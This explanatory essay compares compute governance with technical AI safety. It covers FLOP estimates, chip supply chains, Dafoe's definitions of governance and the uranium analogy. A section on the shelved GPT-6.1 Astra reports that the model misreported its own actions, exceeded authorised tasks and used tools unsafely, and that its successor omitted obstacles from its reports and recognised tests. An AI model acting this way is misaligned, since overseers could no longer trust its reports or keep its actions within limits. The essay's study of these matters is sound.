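# Compute governance and technical AI safety: what the terms mean and how the two routes to safe advanced AI differ

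## Two routes to safe advanced AI, and what compute is

Compute governance and technical AI safety are two approaches to reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technical AI safety is research and engineering on the AI systems themselves, to make them behave safely and to check whether they do. Compute governance works through computing power, or "compute", meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed to build the most capable systems.

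People fear misuse, accidents and loss of control from advanced AI. Misuse is when a criminal group or hostile state uses a capable system for fraud, hacking or making a biological weapon. Accidents happen without ill will, as when a system invents a fact or writes faulty code and somebody relies on it. Loss of control, the most contested fear, is when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts and found it uneven. AI companies had already reported criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report judged that existing systems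 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, and the systems have advanced since.

One route to safe advanced AI is to work on the systems themselves, by training models to refuse dangerous requests, testing what they can do before release, and studying their inner workings. The other is to work on the people and organizations that build and use the systems, through laws, standards, company rules and international agreements. This second route is called AI governance, and compute governance is one part of it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe treats AI governance as a matter of how people and institutions make decisions about AI. The two routes overlap in practice, since a law may require a safety test that only engineers can design.

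Some writers use "AI safety" to mean both responses, and others use it to mean only the technical one. Both uses appear in the volume by Bengio and colleagues. Under the title "AI Safety", they discuss company policies, regulation and society's ability to recover from harm, but their glossary defines safety as a property of an AI system that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Below, "AI safety" has the wide sense, and "technical AI safety" means work on the systems themselves.

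### What goes into an AI system

Modern AI systems are made by combining data, algorithms and compute, which specialists call the "AI triad". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds the people who produce and combine these inputs.

Data is the text, images, sound and other examples used to train a model, much of it from the internet. Developers clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. They also pay people to label examples and grade a model's answers, a business that Sastry and colleagues put at about $5 billion in 2023. Algorithms are the instructions for processing the data. They include the model's architecture, or how its parts connect, and the procedure for training it. Compute carries out these instructions.

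The human contribution is harder to measure, but the transformer shows how important it can be. A group of researchers published this architecture in 2017, and most leading models now use it. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors worked with roughly the amounts of data and compute that had been available before. Their idea let everyone get more capability out of the same chips. This is called an increase in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of capability requires less compute.

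The inputs also differ in how people can use them to make AI safer. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple version of this argument. Designers can try to build an algorithm that follows human intentions, and they can choose less biased data. Compute varies mainly in amount, and adding more tends to make a system more capable without making it safer. On this view, choosing the right compute doesn't make an AI system safe, so the case for governing compute has to rest on the fact that chips are physical objects which a government can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy.

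The word "compute" has several meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for all the computational resources that AI needs, including chips, software and data centres, and note that others use it for the chips alone or for a number of calculations. The context usually makes clear which is meant, except when someone compares an amount of calculation with a speed, where the units matter.

### Training and inference

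A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training is the process of setting those numbers. A developer runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and uses an algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Language models are usually trained to predict the next fragment of a text.

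The first stage, pre-training, uses the most compute. In it, the model acquires its general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for computer graphics but suit AI because they perform many similar calculations at once. Google has its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU). In the next stage, post-training, developers make the model more useful and better behaved by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Post-training has traditionally needed much less compute and much more human labour than pre-training.

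Inference is the use of a model after training. Someone enters a question, and the chips calculate an answer from the parameters, which no longer change. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while training takes thousands. But a popular service runs many copies, and Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute went to inference. Amazon's cloud business had put inference at 90% of its own AI workload, and Google had put it at 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence that inference has long used most AI compute than of how compute is split today.

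Training and inference look different even from outside the data center. A cluster of chips that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model typically reads data stored on site, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues.

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. For about a decade, developers made models more capable mainly by using more compute in training. More recently they have built "reasoning systems", which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer. These steps use additional compute each time the model runs, and taking more of them often produces a better answer to a hard problem in mathematics or programming. Bengio and colleagues found that post-training and extra compute at the time of use accounted for a growing share of the improvement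 since January 2025. Two models with equal training compute may therefore perform quite differently, depending on how long each one runs on a problem.

### How to count compute

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of calculation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure how fast a chip or a whole data centre can calculate. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares FLOP to the distance of a journey, where the time taken depends on the vehicle. Many texts write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate, which are easy to confuse.

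For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model takes as input and produces as output. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2, because the chips multiply each parameter by another number and add the result to a running total. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. The rule ignores some smaller computations, which grow when the model handles very long texts. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

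Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The time needed to perform this amount of computation depends on how fast the chips run. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. No training run sustains the peak, because the chips' arithmetic units are often idle until numbers arrive from memory or from other chips. At 40% of its peak, a plausible level for a large run, an H100 performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the total by that rate gives 1.59 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 4.4 million hours, which is some 500 years for one chip. Ten thousand chips would need about 18 days if they kept the same efficiency together, which is why developers build large clusters.

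The same reasoning gives the compute needed to use the model. Inference doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or less than half a second on one H100 at the rate above (real services are often less efficient). The training run takes as much compute as about 45 billion such answers. A service that gave a billion of them a day would use that much in a month and a half. A reasoning system that gave as many answers a day, but generated 20,000 tokens for each, would use it in a little over two days.

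A published figure for training compute normally covers only the final training run. *Transformative AI and Compute* warns that a project's total compute can be very different once it includes the earlier trial runs, in which developers test designs and settings. Developers also often keep the figure private, so outsiders estimate it from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Errors in these figures matter for regulation as well as engineering, because legal thresholds for AI models are often amounts of training compute.

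### From chip design to cloud customer

A developer that wants several million chip-hours depends on a long supply chain. Nvidia designs the H100, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others, manufactures it. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor cannot appear quickly.

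Few firms compete at these early steps. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%. They put TSMC's share of the 2020 market for making advanced chips to other firms' designs at about 90%, with Samsung holding the rest. These figures are several years old and exclude chips that companies design for their own data centres, such as Google's TPUs.

After fabrication and testing, the chips go into servers, and the servers into data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Training needs these connections because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results as they work on one model. Electrical power is a convenient measure of a site's size. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. On the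 assumptions above, it could complete the 70-billion-parameter training run in just over nine days. Companies are now building sites of about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), roughly forty times as much power.

Most AI developers rent their compute over the internet from a cloud provider, though Google, Amazon and Meta are large enough to own theirs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business outside China. By the time Sastry and colleagues wrote, several of the best-known developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had formed partnerships with these providers.

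A cloud customer rents chips and decides what to run on them, which may include training a new model. A chatbot user receives output from a model that someone else trained and still operates, and the operator can refuse a request or close the user's account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware, owned or rented, can run or alter the model without going through the developer.

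## What AI governance means in Dafoe's account

Allan Dafoe has defined AI governance at least three times, and the wording has shifted. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda written at the University of Oxford, described a field that studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems, meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of the time. The essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020) kept that sentence almost word for word, then described the field in terms of how decisions about AI are made and "what institutions and arrangements would help those decisions to be made well".

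Dafoe's 2018 agenda gives the example of a leading AI laboratory that comes to believe one big push would, within 6 to 24 months, give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion, military intelligence or AI research. Nobody knows which ability would come first, or how hard it would be to build the system safely. For Dafoe, the governance problem is to prepare for that moment, which requires researchers to work out what to advise the laboratory, governments and the public, and which international arrangements would keep firms and countries from a dangerous race.

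In Dafoe's account, technical AI safety deals with how AI is built, and governance deals with the institutions and contexts around it. Those contexts include ordinary matters such as whether the people doing the work have enough time, training and support. A laboratory has a governance problem, for example, if its engineers know how to test a model but get only two days to do it.

### Who decides

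In the 2020 essay, Dafoe lists AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state among the people whose decisions may matter. Only some of them act for an institution. Institutions also make decisions, as when a board votes or a regulator refuses a licence, but in his definition their role is to help people decide well.

Writers on AI safety sometimes shorten Dafoe's account. One version from 2022, which cites his essay, gives AI governance two concerns: how institutions make decisions about AI, and how to deploy it safely. This is easy to remember and often accurate enough, since companies and ministries make many of the important decisions, but it omits individuals who also make decisions, such as an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon or who publishes a dangerous technique. It also emphasizes deployment, although Dafoe's agenda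 covers building AI as well as using it. Safety is also a narrower aim than deciding well, since a government with a perfectly reliable system for watching its citizens could claim to have deployed AI safely.

Dafoe's main historical example of why individuals matter is the attempt by American officials in 1945 and 1946 to bring nuclear weapons under international control. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost scuttled it. Bernard Baruch then distorted the plan and, in Dafoe's judgement, argued for it poorly. With other people in these posts, the same institutions might have produced a different plan.

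### Three perspectives on advanced AI

Which decisions matter most depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like, and the 2020 essay sets out three perspectives on this.

From the superintelligence perspective, the main challenge is an AI agent whose cognitive abilities vastly exceed those of humans and which could threaten human control or even human existence. Dafoe cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century, against 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and unaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. This perspective is most useful if progress is sudden, for instance because AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Governance then has to manage competition between developers, who might neglect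 safety to win. It also has to settle who controls the superintelligence and who shares in the benefits, which Dafoe calls the problem of "constitution design".

The ecology perspective considers a large and varied population of AI systems instead of a single agent. Some may resemble agents, while others are more like services or corporations. Working together, or with people, they could surpass human abilities at important tasks without any one system being in charge. Dafoe's examples come from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagined machine agents displacing humans economically, and from Eric Drexler, who expected many narrow superhuman services and thought they would be easier to build safely.

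On the third view, AI is a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even unremarkable AI could then reduce labour's share of income, make surveillance cheaper, concentrate markets or upset the nuclear balance. Dafoe considered this the closest of the three to the view of most economists and policy analysts.

A person can hold all three views at once, and Dafoe gives weight to each, but they lead to different priorities. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and on their safety expertise and organization. Someone who sees AI as a general purpose technology, like electricity, will see risks, and opportunities to reduce them, throughout society. A policy aimed at a handful of very large training runs fits the superintelligence perspective much better than the general purpose one, because cheap, ordinary systems can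 also shift wages or make repression easier.

### Structural risk

Somebody could usually have prevented the harm from misuse or an accident. A person with better motives wouldn't have misused the system, and a more careful developer would have found the fault. People therefore naturally look for a remedy close to the harm, such as one more check before release.

Dafoe adds structural risk, in which the harm comes from the situation people are in and no person or group is clearly at fault. He compares AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. No engineer could have averted these by building a better engine. AI could improve sensors and speed up the analysis of satellite images, making a country's nuclear weapons easier to find and a first strike more tempting, even if every system worked as designed and nobody intended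 a war.

Competition is the structural risk that matters most for AI developers. When safety work slows development, developers in a close race all have a reason to cut back on it. Dafoe extends the argument to anything people value that makes winning harder, such as privacy or equality, and calls the result "value erosion".

A reader of the essay objected in an online discussion that competition often improves safety. Carmakers and sellers of baby products advertise it, because their customers will pay for it. On this reader's view, AI is different because an unsafe system also harms people who are neither its developer nor its customers, so the trouble comes from these outside costs and not from competition as such. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does nothing for a competitor's performance, and that a race can erode this part even when the competitor alone bears the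 risk. He proposed to measure competitive pressure by how much a competitor's chance of winning changes with its own investment, while the rival's investment stays fixed:

competitive pressure = change in chance of winning ÷ change in own investment

If one developer is far ahead, the ratio is close to zero, and a month of extra testing barely reduces its chance of being first. The ratio can be large when developers are evenly matched. If the same month would cut a developer's chance of being first from 50% to 30%, it may well skip the tests, although both competitors would be better off if both ran them. The objection is right that harm to outsiders makes this much worse, but Dafoe's model explains why better motives or more skilful engineers may not be enough.

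This is also why Dafoe doesn't regard governance as a supplement to technical work. The 2018 agenda lists four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems not fully aligned with human values, and the erosion of values through competition. Technical safety research mainly addresses the misaligned systems. Even if AI systems were obedient, a dictator could use one to make a regime permanent, and two countries heading to war could each use their own.

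### How research helps later decisions

The rest of the 2020 essay is about what researchers can do. Dafoe proposes a two-stage "asset-decision model", in which research produces assets and somebody later uses them, perhaps years later, in a decision with large consequences. An asset can be a technical solution or a strategic insight, but also a shared perception of the risks, a competent adviser, or the reputation and connections that get the adviser a hearing.

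Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing research within this model. On the "product model", the value lies in the written answer to a specific question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this well, because everyone knew what the product should be. On the "field building model", most of the value lies in the benefits to the researchers and their field, including expertise, standing, and training and jobs for junior researchers. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. In a footnote, he says that the product accounts for a larger share of the value in AI safety, though still less than 50%.

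Dafoe doesn't derive these numbers from data, and his own field would gain if funders believed them. The difference between the two fields is more persuasive than either figure. Engineers can use a method for finding deception in a model without ever meeting its inventor, but advice on a treaty depends on details that nobody can know in advance, so it helps more to have someone at hand who understands the problem and whom the negotiators trust. He accepts that the balance changes as a problem becomes urgent and well defined, most of all when people are drafting a constitution for an important new institution. By the same reasoning, written research on AI governance should be worth more once legislators need exact wording for a rule.

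He also thinks the best way to build a field may still be to aim for good written research, much as governments fund basic science on its merits while expecting to gain a skilled workforce.

His main example is the international control of AI, in a future where military competition has made AI research dangerous. He predicts that any detailed plan written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that planning will leave people better prepared. He says such a plan would depend on, among other things, the role of governments, the nature of the risks and "the control points in AI R&D" (research and development). This last phrase is the closest he comes to discussing compute governance, but he doesn't explain it, and compute is not among his topics. Chip factories are an obvious candidate for a control point because so few firms can run the most advanced ones, but he gives no argument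 for choosing them over talent, data or money.

### A later definition and a rival

Dafoe defines AI governance both descriptively and normatively in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Descriptively, it is the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Normatively, it is the aspiration that these promote good decisions, by which he means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. He stresses that governance is "much more than acts of governments" and includes norms and behaviour from every part of society.

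The division removes an ambiguity. In the earlier texts, "AI governance" is mainly the name of a field that studies how to navigate a transition well, which makes it sound as if AI governance were always good. Under the later definition, a country can have bad AI governance. The definition also now focuses on whatever shapes decisions rather than on the decisions themselves. The chapter uses a new set of theoretical lenses, treating AI as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. Superintelligence and ecology no longer have separate headings, but Dafoe still discusses the problem of controlling advanced systems, which he relates to the old political problem of keeping armies and corporations under control.

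In the discussion of the 2020 essay, a reader suggested that AI governance might be all the non-technical work needed to deal with AI risk, and another participant called this definition a favourite. It has a clear boundary, which Dafoe's definition lacks, but it would exclude engineering that supports governance. An example is building a device that lets one country check that another is keeping to an agreement on AI training, even though the device's only purpose is to make the agreement work. Many people now call such work technical AI governance. Dafoe's definition can include it because the device helps people decide whether to sign, and his 2018 agenda already made the "technical landscape" one of the field's three research areas.

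### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The decision is a good test of where the border lies. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model misreported its own actions. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

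These are technical findings. To obtain them, engineers need tasks with known limits, a record of what the model did, and a way to compare that record with the model's own report. But a failure rate does not determine whether a company should release a model. Somebody has to decide how much failure is acceptable and what the company should give up to reduce it. News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. A model trained to stay strictly within its instructions may become "lazy" and give up when a task gets hard, while a more persistent one may push on without permission. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI set that bar itself, and deciding where to set it was governance in Dafoe's sense, even though a company made the decision.

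Press accounts differed on how final the decision was. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described it as a delay, while A News described it as a cancellation. OpenAI eventually released a different version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covered the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

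The same day, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's tests and safeguards. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

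So OpenAI released a model with a known weakness in honest reporting, seven weeks after holding one back partly for that reason. Even with the test results, the company had to judge which failures were tolerable and whether monitoring could make up for them. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the comparison quoted is with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model, and OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

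The case also bears on structural risk. thezvi notes that OpenAI's new model and Anthropic's best one scored about the same in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. Dafoe's model predicts the strongest pressure when competitors are this close, but OpenAI had held a model back in September. There were also pressures in the other direction. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* describes an industry already calling for a slowdown, and executives due to meet President Trump the next day as companies faced demands for more accountability. These reports don't establish that the meeting influenced the decision, but they describe the kind of surroundings that Dafoe's later definition includes in governance.

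### What the definition leaves out

If a company's release decision is governance, then an engineer's choice of how strongly to reward persistence during training might be governance too, as might the choice of which behaviours to test. Technical work involves many decisions about AI, so a definition based on decisions could include all of it.

The contrast in the 2018 agenda can help avoid this if it is applied to questions rather than to people or projects. Whether a training method makes a model report its actions more honestly is a question about the system, and the answer doesn't depend on who is in charge. Whether OpenAI should use the method, how much of the model's usefulness to give up for it, and who may overrule the safety team are questions of governance. The same engineer may deal with both kinds. Read this way, Dafoe's definition excludes the content of technical research but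 includes why people do it, pay for it or ignore it. It also excludes decisions that people make with AI but not about it. For example, a bank's policy of letting a model assess loans falls under AI governance, but the refusal of a particular loan does not.

This meaning of governance is still very broad, which can make claims about governance sound stronger than they are. In 2018 Dafoe called good institutions, including norms and political arrangements, "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the extreme risks. For misaligned systems, this can be true only if the right institutions would either get researchers to solve the technical problem or stop everyone from building the systems until researchers had solved it. The technical problem is just as hard under this claim, which uses "institutions" broadly enough to include the people who must solve it.

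Another reader of the 2020 essay asked why advisers to a crash programme for superintelligence and people who design policies against inequality should belong to one field. The answer given in the discussion was that they need some of the same expertise, and that it was too early to specialise because nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing. This was a reasonable case for a young field, and it implied that subfields would form with time. Classifying a policy as AI governance doesn't specify which decisions it is meant to change, or how. The names of the subfields are more informative. Compute governance, for example, is named after the input it works through, computing power.

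## How compute governance is defined

The term "compute governance" was in use before anyone defined it. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected projects that people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, hoped somebody would take on. Under the heading "Compute Governance ideas", Anderljung called compute "a very promising node", meaning a point in AI development where somebody could usefully intervene. He expected powerful systems to need massive amounts of compute, and he thought it easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because data centres take up space and energy and few companies supply the chips. The possible measures in his list included governments giving academics computing time, cloud companies watching for illegal uses of their machines, and the United States and its allies limiting China's access to advanced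 chips, a power he wanted them to use sparingly.

Lennart Heim gave the subject a narrower purpose in October 2021. In the third part of *Transformative AI and Compute*, he presented compute governance as a subfield of AI governance. He reported that the people he had talked to broadly agreed on its goal, which was to restrict and regulate access for "less cautious actors", but had not agreed on any policies. Heim described his work as exploratory, and the views of the people he consulted are weak evidence about a whole field. He also thought publicly funded AI groups would have to spend far more on computing, as high-energy physicists do on equipment, or fall behind the companies. That concern is about who gets compute, but it has little to do with restricting incautious developers.

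A one-sentence definition followed in March 2022, in a post on the forum LessWrong. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, copied it into its online encyclopedia. The EA Forum's *Compute governance* defines the subfield as the one "concerned with controlling and governing access to computational resources". This definition no longer mentions less cautious actors or states what the control is for. The entry has kept the wording since July 2022, while forum members have used its label for posts on data centres in space, the verification of a US–China deal and a "right to compute".

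By April 2023 Heim's own list had grown to include monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023). The following year he, Anderljung and 17 others published the paper that set out the broad definition. In it, Sastry and colleagues treat compute governance as one of several tools of AI governance and give four examples of governments already using it: investing in domestic chip production and computing, subsidising access for people outside the big technology companies, controlling exports, and making developers report very large training runs. In a summary of the paper, Heim and three of his co-authors give the shortest definition, "using compute as a lever to pursue AI policy goals". The goals they mention include supporting domestic industry and competing with other countries,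 as well as limiting misuse.

Under the narrow definition, compute governance means controlling access to computational resources, for example by banning chip sales to a certain country or requiring a licence for large training runs. The AI Safety Book chapter *Compute Governance* argues that nobody can develop or run AI without compute, so whoever restricts access has some control over which systems exist. Under the broad definition, compute governance means using compute for any aim of AI policy, whether monitoring developers, directing resources or enforcing rules. This definition also covers a chip registry that doesn't restrict purchases, and subsidies for chip manufacturing, which Sastry and colleagues put at $50 billion each for the United States and the European Union.

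Many texts switch between the two meanings without saying so. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, opens its article with control of access to hardware and then lists the full range of uses from the 2024 paper. *AI Governance Day*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes compute governance as "the setting of rules on computing resources to achieve governance". ITU's later *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes it as rules for overseeing access to advanced computing and its use, and the proposals it lists include shared computing for people who have none. In about three years, the goal had widened from keeping compute away from careless developers to almost anything a government might want from AI.

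Readers may wonder who benefits from this broad definition, since five of the 19 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, including Girish Sastry, who is listed first. Heim and colleagues accept that readers will suspect a bias toward the interests of AI developers and call this suspicion healthy, adding that no author necessarily endorses every statement in the paper. It isn't obvious which policies such a bias would favour. A company like OpenAI could gain from public money for chips, and perhaps from licences that smaller rivals can't afford, but limits on large training runs would restrict it before almost anyone else. The paper reports the objection that licensing could shut out competitors. But because the definition covers both subsidies that the industry would welcome and restrictions that it might resist, it helps to check which of them an argument for compute governance supports.

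### Why compute and not data, algorithms or talent

Anderljung's reasons of 2021 had become four properties by 2024. Compute, on this account, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a few firms control its supply. Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on each property:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
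| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The authors also admit that their focus on deep learning, the family of methods that needs the most computing, biases the analysis toward finding compute important.

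A large training run is detectable because it needs a building full of chips, whereas a dataset or an algorithm can be stored on a pocket-sized drive. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A site of that size needs permits, cooling and a great deal of power, and it usually shows up on satellite images. However, most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and an observer can't tell from outside what the machines are calculating.

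A resource is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and nobody else can use the capacity that one customer is using. Once data or an algorithm is public, its owner can't take the copies back. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. Talent falls in between. A government can pay for training and refuse visas, but civil liberties rightly limit what it may do to a researcher. Researchers can also withhold their own talent, as when protests by Google employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract.

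Chips are easy to quantify because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and connections. Developers can also count the tokens in a dataset, but that count is a poor measure of their quality. Skill is even harder to quantify. Citation counts are one of the few available measures of a scientist's output, but they favour older researchers and mean different things in different fields.

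Supply is concentrated, with Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in the strongest positions, though this reflects today's market more than the nature of chips. Concentration makes the other properties more useful, because a government can find out where chips are going by asking a handful of companies. By contrast, anyone with a web crawler can collect text. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that policy proposals often rely on such properties without showing that the controls are technically feasible.

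The four properties make compute easier to govern, whether or not the aim is to reduce danger. A ministry can use them to deny chips to a reckless developer or to supply a favoured one. The broad definition therefore fits the argument for compute better than the narrow one does. The last column of the table also shows a limit that applies to both definitions. Compute may be easy to govern during training, but the trained model is a file that is easy to hide and copy.

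### The comparison with uranium

People who want to control chips often compare them to uranium, and Sastry and colleagues develop the comparison in an appendix. Processing turns mined uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, producing weakly enriched uranium for power stations or highly enriched uranium that can be used in bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that may or may not reach a dangerous level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could track quantities at several stages of each.

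Nuclear inspectors track material from the mine onward with site visits, remote cameras and serial numbers. They watch enrichment especially closely because it determines a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could make enough material for one weapon. Sastry and colleagues imagine similar records for chips, from the factory to the data centre. Compute may be easier to control in one respect, because a single company performs some steps in making advanced chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Sastry and colleagues give the nuclear regime some credit for the absence of any nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, though they concede that North Korea still got nuclear weapons.

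The analogy between chips and uranium is inexact. Uranium is the material being processed, whereas chips do the processing, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. An inspector can work out roughly how many bombs a country could build from its stock of highly enriched uranium. A count of chips is less informative, because training doesn't use them up and the same cluster can train a translation system one month and something dangerous the next. Inspectors would need to know what the chips had been used for as well as how many there were. They also couldn't detect chips by their radiation, which is one of the best ways to find uranium.

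A more damaging difference is that someone with a published or stolen model doesn't need to do the large training run. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, because a country also needs the material. Sastry and colleagues conclude that releasing a model's parameters could undermine a regime based on controlling chips in a way that has no obvious nuclear parallel.

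AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, adds three objections. First, AI has ordinary uses in every sector, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is as a weapon. Second, chips are harder to keep from rivals than plutonium or enriched uranium, as reports of large-scale smuggling to China suggest, and rivals can learn to make their own. Third, the value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. The third objection is hard to answer, because breakout time depends on a definite endpoint and no amount of training compute provides one, so any threshold for AI is partly arbitrary. However, the commentary uses the narrow definition, and its objections count mainly against denying people compute and matter less to a government that only wants to know who is training what.

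The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepted that AI and nuclear technology both need scarce physical inputs, but saw a sharp division between civil and military nuclear programmes that AI lacks. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* counters in its historical discussion that most proliferation crises were disputes over where that division lay, and that states had to negotiate the thresholds because the technology didn't determine them. This is a fair correction, although the negotiators could at least argue about a level of enrichment, while nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is with comparable precision.

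The comparison can still be useful despite such differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many uses of the analogy don't depend on close similarity. One such use is learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. One of the reviewed works traces the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to the belief that it would lock in American dominance, and warns that rivals will see similar AI proposals the same way. The "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, combines domestic regulation with sharing the benefits of AI and restricting the supply of key inputs to countries that don't take part. Nuclear governance has long let some countries have material for power stations while denying it to others, so anyone who models compute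 governance on uranium controls has a reason to prefer the broad definition.

### Hard cases

Both definitions cover a ban on selling AI chips to reckless developers. They differ or become unclear when someone provides compute to others, only measures it, or acts without AI in mind.

A public compute fund for academics is one way of distributing compute. The US and UK governments have created national AI research resources partly to narrow the gap between universities and companies, and the European Union lends out supercomputers that it owns jointly with its member states. The broad definition clearly includes such funds. Whether the narrow definition includes them depends on whether a fund's aim matters as well as its control over access. The people who run a fund control access to its machines, since they choose among applicants, but they aren't doing so to keep compute from careless people,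 which was the goal Heim reported in 2021.

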